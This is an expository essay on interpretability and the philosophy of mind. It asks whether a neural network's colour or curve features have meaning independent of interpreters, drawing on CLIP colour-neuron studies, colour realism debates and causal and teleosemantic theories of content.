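# Whether learned features of perceptual categories have meaning independent of interpretation

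## What a feature is and what the question asks

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a large arithmetical function, and training adjusts its parameters until its outputs suit some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Nobody writes the intermediate steps of the computation by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part of the network does. Many of their findings are claims about meaning, for example that one part of an image network is a detector for red and another for curves.

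Such a claim goes beyond the arithmetic because it treats the number as being about something. Perhaps the number is about red regardless of who looks, much as tree rings record a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. Or perhaps the researcher supplies the meaning by choosing the pictures, the method and the word "red". Colour is a good test case for the two views because people have measured it carefully and philosophers have argued for centuries about what it is. Curves are a useful second case because their geometry is much less disputed.

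### From a picture or a sentence to activations

An image network receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue light. Each of the many units in the first layer multiplies the numbers in a patch of the grid by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. A unit with positive weights on the red numbers and negative weights on the green and blue ones outputs a large number for a red patch and little or nothing for a green one. The next layer does the same with the activations of the first, and so on up to the last layer, which outputs a score for each possible answer.

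With text, a program first cuts the sentence into words or pieces of words and replaces each with a list of numbers that the network learned in training. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer then adds to these lists. One part of the layer brings in information from other positions in the sentence, and another part transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a running sum, in which the list after any layer is the original list plus everything the layers have added so far.

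A layer's activations form a point in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. Suppose a layer has only two units, and a picture gives them the activations 3 and 4. Reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The first unit's activation, 3, is the reading along the direction (1, 0), since 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3. A unit is therefore a special case of a direction, one that runs along an axis.

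*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the axes have no special status in some layers. An engineer could scramble the axes of such a layer with an invertible transformation, undo the scrambling in the next weights, and get a network that behaves identically but has different axes. In other layers, a function acts on each unit separately, for example by setting negative sums to zero. The units there are natural places to look for features because of how the network is built, not because of an analyst's preference.

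Even there, a unit may respond to more than one property. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of a model that processes both images and text, describes a unit that is most active for images with squares, circles and the colour pink. One explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have units by giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Many researchers therefore now search for directions, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

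Researchers usually call what they find in a network a "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word: single neurons (units), directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and components of a circuit (a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour). In a sense broad enough for most of this work, a feature is a unit, a direction or a low-dimensional region of activation space that an analyst proposes as one meaningful part of what the network encodes.

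### Vehicle, content and label

A worse ambiguity is that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a curve detector with weights running into it, and for something in the picture, such as a dog's head. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, collects passages that use the word in each sense, sometimes in the same article. The post recommends a distinction that philosophers of mind already use, between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In a network, the vehicle is an activation or a direction.

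*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same distinction separates research on what networks represent from research on which parts of them do the representing. Content also introduces a standard of correctness. If a unit's content is red, the unit is in error when it is highly active and nothing red is present. Philosophers call this error misrepresentation, and a number alone cannot misrepresent anything.

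The third thing is the label, the word or description that an analyst or a program attaches to a feature. Changing a label from "red" to "crimson" changes nothing in the network. Labels can be wrong, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from an example. A label can also fit and still leave it unclear what the feature represents. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron in a language model that is highly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards blue-related concepts when researchers raise it. They conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. That label is reasonable, but the behaviour they describe would fit a neuron about the colour as well as one about an English word that turns up near "sky" and "sea".

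### A unit that is active for red things

A unit in an image network might have an activation of 9 for a fire engine, 8 for a bowl of tomatoes, and close to 0 for a lawn or a snowfield. An analyst who collects the hundred pictures with the highest activations and sees red in every one might label the unit "red". The example is idealised but plausible. According to Williams and colleagues, the idea that single units encode attributes such as red goes back to early work on image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues give the colour red as their first example of what each neuron in an ideal classifier would detect.

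At least four contents fit what the analyst saw, and each occurs in some picture without the other three.

1. Reddish pixel values. A white wall under a red lamp has them, though the wall is white.
2. Red surfaces. A red car under strong blue-green light still has red paint, though its pixels may come out grey.
3. Objects that are typically red. An unripe strawberry is one, though it is green.
4. The word "red". It can stand on a page in black ink.

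Whether the unit is right depends on which of these is its content. If it is highly active for the white wall under the lamp, its response is correct if its content is reddish pixel values but incorrect if its content is red surfaces, even though the activation is the same. Ordinary photographs do little to settle which it is, since a fire engine in daylight has reddish pixels, red paint and a typical colour. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining why a state is about one of these rather than "any of the above" the disjunction problem.

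Researchers have found real units that respond to a similarly varied set of inputs. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a system trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to score how well a text fits an image. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, report a unit in CLIP that fires for the colour yellow and for images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

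Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, separated the possibilities more systematically. They generated 495,000 images of colour words in mismatched colours, such as "red" in green letters on a yellow background, and sorted CLIP's image units by what the most activating images had in common. Some units responded to one colour, whether in the letters or the background. Some responded to one colour word in any ink, and some to writing of any kind. Others responded to a colour as a word, as ink and as background, and Arias and colleagues write that such a unit "captures the concept of the color in full".

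The sorting doesn't fully support that last step. It does separate the word "red" from visible red, which is an advance on looking at photographs. But the images are flat, computer-made patches of colour with no lamps or shadows, so pixel values always match surface colours, and the images include no objects that are typically red. A unit that is active for both the word and the ink might have one abstract content, the colour red however it is shown, or it might equally have two contents that share a name. To help separate colour from objects, the study also compares each unit's activation for the hundred image patches that activate it most with its activation for the same patches in grey. If the activation hardly drops, the unit was responding mainly to shape.

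The word "red" belongs on the list because a written colour name can affect how a model classifies colour. When Arias and colleagues had CLIP choose a colour name for the ink of a word on a white background, it picked the ink colour for 16.7% of the images and the colour the word named for 81.1%.

### Three questions

The question of whether a feature "really" means red combines at least three questions. The first is whether the content would exist without an interpreter. If it would, it is observer-independent. The second is whether the finding holds under a different method. If the finding changes while the network stays the same, it is relative to analysis. The third is whether the content matches a human category, such as the range of colours that English speakers call red. The example unit shows why a yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, although people often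 assume it does.

Suppose the unit is in a network that sorts fruit, and that training and use alone are enough to give it a content. Its content might be the range of hues from deep orange to crimson, because the fruit is ripe in that range. This content would be observer-independent and would match no ordinary colour word, though an analyst would probably still label the unit "red". Researchers allow for such cases. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to define features as humanly understandable properties, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may pick up some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, likewise prefer to define features as independent components of the network, whether or not they match human concepts.

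Suppose that ten teams using ten different methods all find this unit and the same hundred pictures. The finding is very robust, but all hundred pictures may fit several of the four contents, so the teams agree only on the vehicle. Someone who holds that all content comes from interpreters can also accept all their results and add that the teams interpret alike.

A feature's match with a human category can also be genuine but hold only for a particular method or choice of settings. One method might return a single feature whose activation rises and falls at the boundaries of what English speakers call "red", while another method, applied to the same layer, returns separate features for scarlet, brick and crimson. Williams and colleagues discuss this kind of splitting in sparse autoencoders, where the experimenter's settings lead to finer or coarser features and nobody has a principled way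 to choose between them.

A negative answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a negative answer to another either. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition, since biologists find mechanisms at several levels of one organism. On that view, a network could have both a coarse feature for red and a fine one for scarlet. A method may also fail to find a feature that a network has. OpenAI's 2021 post *Multimodal neurons*, on work by Goh and colleagues, mentions that CLIP could often identify photographs from San Francisco, although the researchers found no unit for the city. They suspected that the city was represented by a direction or some more complex shape in activation space.

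Human influence on a network can also be confused with a need for human interpretation. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so if one of its features matches the English category red, the captions may well be the reason. The feature's content would then depend on people for its history, but that doesn't imply that anyone needs to interpret the network today for the feature to have that content. Similarly, a dog that a trainer taught to respond to the word "sit" doesn't need an onlooker to respond to it now.

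### Scales for comparing colours

To find out whether a network's red matches a person's, researchers need a common way to arrange colours, and most use one of three systems.

The hue circle arranges hues in a loop from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. No single wavelength of light produces these purples. The circle shows which hues are neighbours and which are opposites, but not how light or strong a colour is.

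CIELAB is a colour space that uses three numbers to describe each colour's lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. An international standards body designed it in 1976 so that distances between colours roughly match the differences people see. Distances between raw pixel values match those differences much less closely.

The World Color Survey used 330 standard colour chips from the Munsell system, which orders colours by hue, lightness and strength. Of these, 320 cover forty hues at eight levels of lightness, and ten run from white through grey to black. Field workers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages to name every chip. An experimenter can present the same chips to a network and compare its colour boundaries with those of the speakers.

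## Whether colour itself depends on observers

"Red surfaces" sounds the most ordinary of the four contents that would fit a unit active for red things, but it presupposes that surfaces have colours. Many colour scientists deny that they do. In *Color realism and color science*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) quote the vision scientist Stephen Palmer's textbook claim that "there is no color independent of an observer", and they think this may be the most popular view in the field. Someone who shares it may conclude that a network's feature for red can't have a meaning of its own.

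That conclusion treats two kinds of observer as one, the perceiver who looks at the fire engine and the interpreter who looks at the network. Whether colour depends on perceivers is an old dispute, and much of it depends on how little of the light the eye registers.

### Metamers

A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. When a lamp lights the surface, the light that reaches the eye is the lamp's light multiplied by the reflectance at each wavelength. Colour vision reduces this light to three responses, one from each type of cone cell, and each type is sensitive to a broad range of wavelengths. Two lights with different spectra look the same if they produce the same three responses, and such lights are called metamers. Two surfaces with different reflectances are also metamers if they match in this way under a given lamp.

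In a small model of how this happens, the visible spectrum has four bands, numbered from the short-wavelength end, and an eye has three sensors that each add up the light in two neighbouring bands. Light from surface A has strengths (2, 3, 2, 3) in the four bands, and light from surface B has strengths (3, 2, 3, 2).

| Sensor | Surface A | Surface B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-wave (bands 3 + 4) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
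| Middle-wave (bands 2 + 3) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Short-wave (bands 1 + 2) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Lights A and B differ in every band, yet both produce the responses 5, 5, 5 in the eye, and no later processing of those three numbers can recover the difference. Many other lights produce the same responses. A and B differ by (1, −1, 1, −1), a pattern that sums to zero over any two neighbouring bands, so adding or subtracting any amount of it leaves the responses unchanged. Even the uneven light (0, 5, 0, 5) gives 5, 5, 5.

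The match depends on the lamp. Suppose the lamp gave 10 units of light in each band, which means A reflects 20, 30, 20 and 30 per cent and B reflects 30, 20, 30 and 20 per cent. If the lamp's output in band 4 doubles, A sends out (2, 3, 2, 6) and B sends out (3, 2, 3, 4). The long-wave sensor now reads 8 for A and 7 for B, so the surfaces no longer match. The match also depends on the eye, since a creature with an extra sensor for band 1 alone would have told the surfaces apart under the original light. According to Byrne and Hilbert, there is reason to think that metameric pairs are uncommon among natural objects, though colour technology produces many approximate ones.

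### Colour as a property of surfaces

Byrne and Hilbert defend what they take to be a minority view among colour scientists, that tomatoes really are red and that redness is a type of reflectance. Their case rests on colour constancy. A tomato doesn't seem to change colour when someone carries it from a sunny garden into a kitchen with an incandescent bulb, although the light it sends to the eye changes considerably. If people are mostly right about colours, red must be something that the tomato keeps through the move and that vision could estimate from the responses of the cones. Reflectance plausibly meets both conditions. Byrne and Hilbert also challenge definitions of colour that refer to perceivers. Green things tend to look green, but square things also tend to look square, and nobody concludes that squareness is a tendency to look square.

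Metamers rule out the simplest version of this view, on which every shade is one specific reflectance. A and B look the same shade but reflect light differently. Byrne and Hilbert therefore identify each colour with a set of reflectances. They needed sets anyway, since two purple things seldom have exactly the same reflectance. A physicist would see no reason to group the members of such a set together, but whether a surface's reflectance belongs to the set doesn't depend on observers. Byrne and Hilbert point out that rubies would have had their type of reflectance even if humans had never evolved.

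In a commentary on Byrne and Hilbert's article, Huettel, Polger and Riley object that every reflectance belongs to infinitely many sets, and that only facts about what people can tell apart make one of those sets the set of reds. They compare it to the set of things between two and three feet away from themselves. Those things exist independently of them, but which ones are in the set depends on where they stand. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because their set changes as they move, whereas the set of reflectances that give 5, 5, 5 under a fixed lamp would stay the same if every eye of that type disappeared. Facts about people explain why anyone is interested in this set, but they do not determine which surfaces belong to it.

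The philosopher C. L. Hardin raises a harder objection. Some yellows have no trace of red or green, while every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. Hardin argues that if yellow and orange are physical properties, there should be a matching physical difference between them, and nobody knows of one outside the nervous system. Byrne and Hilbert answer that vision represents surfaces as having proportions of four hue magnitudes, so that an orange might be 60 per cent red and 40 per cent yellow. A surface has some of the red magnitude if, under light with equal energy at every wavelength, it would stimulate the long-wave cones more than the middle-wave ones. In a commentary on Byrne and Hilbert, Hardin replies that this definition only sounds independent of perceivers. The balance between the cone responses differs from person to person, and within one person it shifts with brightness, the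 size of the stimulus and what the eye has adapted to.

### When normal perceivers disagree

People differ widely in how they see colour. Byrne and Hilbert cite an experiment in which 50 people picked the light that looked pure green to them, neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light 15 nanometres to either side of pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish. Much of the variation comes from pigment in the lens and the macula, the central part of the retina, and some comes from the pigments in the cones. People who differ in these ways can all pass the standard tests for normal colour vision.

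A colour chip can look pure green to one normal perceiver and bluish green to another. *Into the Rabbit Hole*, a survey of this debate, sorts theories of colour by whether they count both perceivers, at most one, or neither as right.

Byrne and Hilbert hold that when two people disagree about which chip is pure green, at most one of them is right. They accept that people often misperceive exact shades and that nobody may ever find out which chip is pure green. They don't think this is a reason to deny that some chip is, just as a detective may have good reason to believe there was a murder without having a clear suspect. But a detective can look for evidence other than more opinions about who did it. Byrne and Hilbert concede that there is no test for colour equivalent to using a ruler to settle whether a shape is square.

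Hardin holds that neither perceiver is right, because nothing has the colours that people see, a view philosophers call eliminativism. As *Into the Rabbit Hole* reconstructs his argument, if an object had a definite colour, it should be possible to determine that colour by looking, but this would require a principled choice of perceiver, background and lighting, and no such choice exists. The "standard observer" of colour science is an average, and most people would see its pure yellow as slightly reddish or greenish. A drawback of eliminativism is that it makes every visual experience at least partly an illusion. The argument also infers that there is no fact about an object's colour because there is no principled way to choose the conditions for determining it, and Byrne and Hilbert reject this inference. Dedrick (1996), in *Can Colour be Reduced to Anything?*, agrees with Hardin's criticism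 of theories that put colour in the external world, but argues that parallel problems may arise for Hardin's own attempt to reduce colour experience to states of the nervous system.

In *Color Relationalism*, Cohen argues that two different colour appearances of the same object can both be right. His example is a single strip that looks lighter and greener on a yellowish background, and darker and yellower on a greenish one. Calling both appearances wrong would come close to saying that nobody ever sees a colour correctly. Calling only one right would be arbitrary, because any fact in its favour has a counterpart on the other side. Cohen thinks the best explanation for both being right is that colours are relations between objects, perceivers and circumstances. One chip can be pure green for one person in a certain light and bluish green for another, just as Aristotle can be the teacher of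 Alexander whether or not he is also the teacher of Cleopatra. Cohen therefore has to give up the strong intuition that nothing can be two colours all over at once.

Cohen's relationalism also has to explain how anyone could be wrong about a colour. In *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception*, he grants that a theory that made such errors impossible would be hard to believe. He answers that everyday colour words refer to coarser relations, namely how things look to the perceivers and in the conditions that matter in the conversation. Someone who sees a car as grey under a sodium lamp is right about its colour for them in that light, but wrong if they conclude that it is grey in the everyday sense. Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, still find "insuperable problems" in the theory.

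In *The Reality of Color Is Perception*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that colours are properties of perceptual processes, meaning interactions between perceivers and physical objects. She therefore rejects an assumption behind the disagreement about the chip, that a colour would have to belong to the chip. Strictly, on her view, distant mountains aren't blue, but people see them in a blue way, or "bluely" in the wording of her post *Sensing Bluely*. She draws on experiments about how colour vision works with the rest of vision, which suggest to her that seeing in colour reveals things, not only their hues. On this account, perception succeeds when it guides action well. Two people who see the chip differently can both succeed, so there is no need to call all colour experience an illusion or to decide which of them is right.

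Chirimuuta's account fits badly with ordinary belief about things nobody is looking at. Most people think a tomato in a closed refrigerator is red, but no perceptual process is happening there. Chirimuuta could reply that people would see it redly if they opened the door, though someone who thinks colours are relations could say nearly the same. *Outside Color from Just Outside* (2017), a largely sympathetic commentary, describes her as rejecting the idea that colour experience represents anything. If so, her view has the unusual consequence that an odd experience of colour can be unhelpful but not false.

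None of these positions is generally accepted. Variation between normal perceivers counts most strongly against the idea that every object has one exact shade that people could come to know. It is much weaker evidence against the rougher claim that tomatoes are red and lawns are not, and this rougher kind of difference is what matters for the example unit.

### The human observer in image files

Before an image network starts training, the spectra in its training images have already been grouped according to human vision. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted a Standard Observer, an average derived from experiments in which people matched colours. The Standard Observer assigns three numbers to any light, and two lights get the same numbers if they match for this average person. sRGB, the usual standard for digital pictures, defines its red, green and blue by such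 numbers. *Into the Rabbit Hole* includes an illustration made by computing how the CIE observer would respond to a simulated scene and converting the result to sRGB. Real cameras only approximate the observer's responses, because their sensors don't have quite the same sensitivities as human cones.

Suppose a file records surfaces A and B both as 5, 5, 5. A network's activations depend on the numbers it receives, so if two pictures differ only in showing A or B, every unit has the same activation for both, even though the surfaces' spectra differ. The network might still distinguish the surfaces if one of them usually appeared on round objects, but it would be relying on shape. If the pictures came from a camera with a fourth sensor for band 1, a network could learn to separate the surfaces by their light alone.

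Bee vision provides a real example of the same limit. Like humans, honeybees have three types of colour receptor, but theirs are sensitive to ultraviolet light and not to red. A flower that looks uniformly yellow to people has two colours for a bee if only its centre reflects ultraviolet. Ordinary photographs don't record ultraviolet, so a network that learns only from them can't develop a feature for the centre's ultraviolet reflectance.

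Human vision therefore limits what any colour feature in such a network could track. But it doesn't determine where the network puts the border between red and orange, and networks may form their own colour categories. It also doesn't require anyone to interpret the network, and neither does CLIP's training on human captions.

### Perceivers and interpreters

Even if colour depends on observers, it does not follow that what a colour unit is about depends on someone reading its activations. The observers on whom colour would depend are those who see coloured things, such as fire engines.

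Being poisonous to dogs is a relation to dogs, and chocolate has this property because of what it does to them. Engineers could train a network to sort foods by it. If training and use can give a unit any content at all, they could give one the content *poisonous to dogs* without any dog inspecting the network. The unit would represent something about dogs, but dogs wouldn't make it represent that. Similarly, if being red is a matter of looking a certain way to typical people in daylight, a unit could represent that relation without anyone interpreting it that way.

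Cohen needs this point for human vision and defends it with similar examples. Minds evidently represent relational properties such as being humorous, or being nutritious for a creature with a certain metabolism. Whatever explains how they do so may also explain how visual states represent relational colours. The philosopher Adam Pautz objects, Cohen reports, that on standard theories a state represents what it has the function of indicating in the general population. Pautz argues that no state could have the function of indicating something as specific as red for one person under one light, because such properties hardly ever recur. Cohen replies that these theories already have trouble with simpler cases. Even if the objection succeeds, it applies only to very specific relations, not to a coarse one such as looking red to most people in daylight. It also concerns which properties a state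 can represent, and does not imply that an interpreter must supply the content.

The curvature of a line doesn't depend on perceivers in the way colour might. If the argument about red were valid, it should also be valid to argue that a curve detector's content is independent of observers because curvature is. But an ink mark on a map can stand for a curved coastline only because people use it that way, even though the coastline's shape is objective. Whether a property depends on observers therefore doesn't settle where a state that represents it gets its content.

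Interpreters do affect what a unit's label means. On Cohen's account, the speaker's context determines which perceivers and conditions the word "red" is relative to. An analyst who labels a unit "red" probably has people in mind, while one who studies bird vision may have birds in mind, so the two would ascribe different properties to the unit with the same word. But the unit's content, if it has any, stays the same whichever analyst labels it.

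### What the red unit could be about

A person's position on colour affects which contents the unit with an activation of 9 for a fire engine could have. It can also affect whether the unit correctly represents a white wall under a red lamp.

If red is a type of reflectance, the unit could be about surfaces of that type, and a high activation for the wall would be an error. Such a unit ought to discount the lighting at least partly. Researchers can check this with pictures taken under coloured light.

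If red is a relation between things and observers, the analyst has to ask which observers and conditions matter. The unit might represent how things look to typical people in the current light. The wall may well look reddish to them, so the unit's response could be correct. The unit might instead represent how surfaces look to typical people in daylight, in which case its response to the wall is an error. Counting the network itself as a perceiver, and defining red for it as whatever activates the unit, would make error impossible. The unit would then have no content in the sense at issue, which requires that a state can be wrong about something.

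If nothing is red, a unit about red surfaces is as wrong about the fire engine as it is about the wall. This is coherent, because a state can be about something that doesn't exist, as beliefs about witches were. But an eliminativist has good reason to look for another content, because redness that nothing has can't activate the unit. Reddish pixel values can, and so can light of the kind that gives people experiences of red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can deny that colours exist as people experience them and still accept colours that scientists define for their own purposes, and a unit could be about one of those.

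Chirimuuta's account is the hardest to apply to the example. Her perceptual processes involve psychological subjects, and it is far from clear that an image classifier is one. If it is not, the network does not see, though a unit could perhaps still represent that people see certain things redly. If it is, the unit's activity may be part of seeing redly, which would make red a property of that process rather than something the unit represents.

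On all of these views, the unit could still represent reddish pixel values, because those are numbers in a file whatever redness is. But it doesn't follow that the unit does represent them. A network that learned to find fire engines also learned from pixel values, and we can't use a theory of colour to determine whether its unit is about those values or the engines' paint.

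## Content fixed by causes, training and use

If a theory of colour can't settle whether the unit is about pixel values or paint, something else about the network must settle it. To determine what a state is about, many philosophers of mind look to what causes it, what effects it has and how it arose. These are facts about the state whether or not anyone interprets it.

The symbol "%", like a mark on a map, means what it does only because people use it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls such meaning derived. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the usual argument that not all meaning can be derived. The word "cat" is plausibly about cats because of the thoughts it prompts in people. If those thoughts also needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another, and so on without end, leaving the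 meaning unexplained. The argument supports the view that some content, most obviously in minds, needs no interpreter. It doesn't show that a unit in an image network has such content, and Shea admits that there is no agreed account of what determines the content of any mental state.

Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most accounts of what a state represents rely on two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. On the use principle, it represents what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Interpretability researchers already apply the information principle when they label a unit by the pictures that activate it, and the use principle when they raise its activation and watch the output.

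### Information about several things at once

A state carries information about a condition if the condition is more or less probable given the state than it is otherwise. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. Wu (2026) points out in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that such relations occur throughout the physical world and do not require a cognitive system.

Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 photographs through the network, and 100 of them give the red unit an activation above 5. The analyst then counts how many photographs meet each of the four conditions that the unit might be about.

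| Condition | All 1,000 photographs | The 100 that activate the unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddish pixel values | 200 (20%) | 98 (98%) |
| Red surface | 150 (15%) | 90 (90%) |
| Typically red object | 80 (8%) | 56 (56%) |
| The word "red" | 10 (1%) | 3 (3%) |

Every probability rises when the unit is active, so the unit carries information about all four conditions. Choosing the strongest link doesn't help much, because which link is strongest depends on the measure. Reddish pixel values then have the highest probability, but they become only 4.9 times as probable, while objects that are typically red become seven times as probable. The figures would also differ for the same network if the photographs were taken under coloured lamps, so the finding is relative to analysis unless a theory specifies which set of photographs counts.

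Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes how the primary visual cortex responds strongly when someone sees a natural scene on a computer screen. That response alone doesn't show whether the area detects scenes, images on screens, or simple features such as edges and colour patches. Researchers can fit a statistical model that includes several candidate features and estimates how much of the activity each explains that the others don't. Poldrack warns that this compares only the features the researcher thought to include, so the right one may be a related feature that was left out.

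The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter relation called indication. An event indicates a condition only if, under certain background conditions, the probability of the condition given the event is one. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports his example of a doorbell. Its ringing indicates that someone is at the door in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, but not if squirrels ring them too. By this standard, the unit indicates none of the four conditions in the table. If the background conditions include daylight and accurate cameras, it might indicate both reddish pixels and red surfaces. The stricter relation rules out some candidates, but it doesn't distinguish between two that always occur together.

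Indication also cannot be mistaken. If a doorbell's ring indicates a visitor, there is a visitor. Content has to allow for misrepresentation, so its connection to the world must be looser than indication.

### Why causes leave no room for error

The simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The red unit would then represent white walls under red lamps and anything else that activates it, so it could never misrepresent anything.

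This is the disjunction problem in the form the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. If a fox in bad light makes someone think "dog", a causal theory has to explain why the thought means *dog* and is false, rather than meaning *dog or fox* and being true. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that machine learning has inherited the problem. Finding that two networks organise their activations alike establishes a correlation, but it doesn't show which of the many things correlated with those activations either network represents.

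One fix is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions. Daylight is normal, so this excludes the lamp. But in daylight the paint and the pixels are both still causes, and the restriction doesn't explain why the content should be *red surface* rather than *red surface in daylight*. Fodor also asked why a state should have the same content in bad conditions as in good ones.

His own solution, asymmetric dependence, says that a state means *dog* if three conditions hold: it is a law that dogs cause the state, anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and this dependence holds at a single time. Foxes cause the state only because people mistake them for dogs, but dogs would cause it even if foxes didn't. The third condition excludes cases where one causal link depends on another only because the other came first. For example, Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell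 only because they already salivated at food, but their salivation doesn't mean *food*.

If cameras began to record red paint as grey, red surfaces would stop activating the red unit, but reddish pixel values would still activate it. If an engineer changed the weights so that reddish pixel values no longer activated the unit, red surfaces would stop activating it too. The link to surfaces therefore depends on the link to pixels, but not the reverse. By Fodor's conditions, the unit is about reddish pixel values, and its response to the wall is correct.

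That definite answer may be wrong, because the same reasoning would imply that people's thoughts are about images on their retinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a dog produces many different patterns of light and sound, and that a person can lose the response to one and keep the others. In that case, no single link is fundamental, and the theory may yield no content at all. The same problem could arise for the unit, because "reddish pixel values" covers countless patterns and an engineer could remove the unit's response to one of them.

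The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also objected that electrodes could probably trigger almost any brain state, whether or not its usual causes still worked. This objection is especially hard to avoid for networks, because a researcher can set the unit's value to 9 directly, without showing the network a picture, and this doesn't depend on anything red. Fodor's second condition therefore fails for every unit in every network, unless he can exclude such interventions without presupposing what the unit is about.

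### Functions and the frog

Teleosemantic theories explain error in terms of function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them for the pumping. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood but fails to perform it. If a state can likewise have the function of responding to red, it is in error when it responds to something else.

In his later work, Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He tested this on ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull towards magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down to low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A bar magnet can draw them upward instead, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly. Evolution supports both descriptions,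 because the magnets indicated low oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

The standard example in this dispute is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. To find the content of the frog's internal state, the philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at the state's consumer, the system that uses it, which here is the system for catching prey. She asks what had to be true on the past occasions when using the state helped that system survive in the population. Food had to be present, so on her account the content is *frog food*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food.

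Karen Neander works out what the frog's visual state represents from how the frog produces it. No part of the frog's visual system is sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. It favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, so on her view the state represents those. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet therefore makes no error, but a brain-damaged frog that attacks an experimenter's hand does.

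Fodor argued that such theories leave content undetermined. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together, selection for detecting one was equally selection for detecting the other, and any choice between them comes from whoever describes the function. Defenders reply that selection depends on causes, which is why the heart's function is pumping and not thumping. This reply works for hearts, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties were causes. The frog got its food by detecting something small, dark and moving. Millikan and Neander choose between the two properties only by picking different links in the causal chain, and each then has to defend that choice on other grounds. Neander argues that scientific explanations of how frogs see refer to the visible features.

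The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind animals, the kimu, until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it helped the kimu avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are nearby, and no kimu represents red. Pietroski finds this incredible, since a kimu would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts the result. On Neander's theory, the state means red.

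Neander's and Millikan's approaches disagree in the same way about the fruit sorter, whose unit responds to hues from deep orange to crimson. The unit would be about those hues on Neander's approach, but about ripeness on Millikan's, because the sorting succeeded when the fruit was ripe. If a dyed, unripe plum activates the unit, the activation is an error only on Millikan's view. The label "red" is roughly right on Neander's view and wrong on Millikan's, though neither view gives the analyst any part in determining the content.

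### Swampman and the lucky network

If content depends on history, two physically identical things can differ in content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp producing an exact copy of him, Swampman, who would chat with Davidson's friends just as Davidson would. *Teleosemantics* in its usual form implies that Swampman has no thoughts, because selection never gave his parts any functions. *What really lives in the swamp* takes his thoughtful answers as evidence that he does have representations, and so as a counterexample to this view.

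Some teleosemanticists answer that intuitions about such a creature aren't reliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, though people may want to call it that. Others compare content with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water, and a state without the right history might likewise only look like a representation.

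In the network version, a program fills a network with random weights that by chance exactly match those of the trained fruit sorter. Both networks have the same activations for every picture. On a historical theory, a unit in the trained network could be about ripe fruit while its twin in the random one is about nothing, and an analyst who had only the weights and activations couldn't tell which was which. A downloaded copy of the trained sorter is different because its weights come from the training, not from chance.

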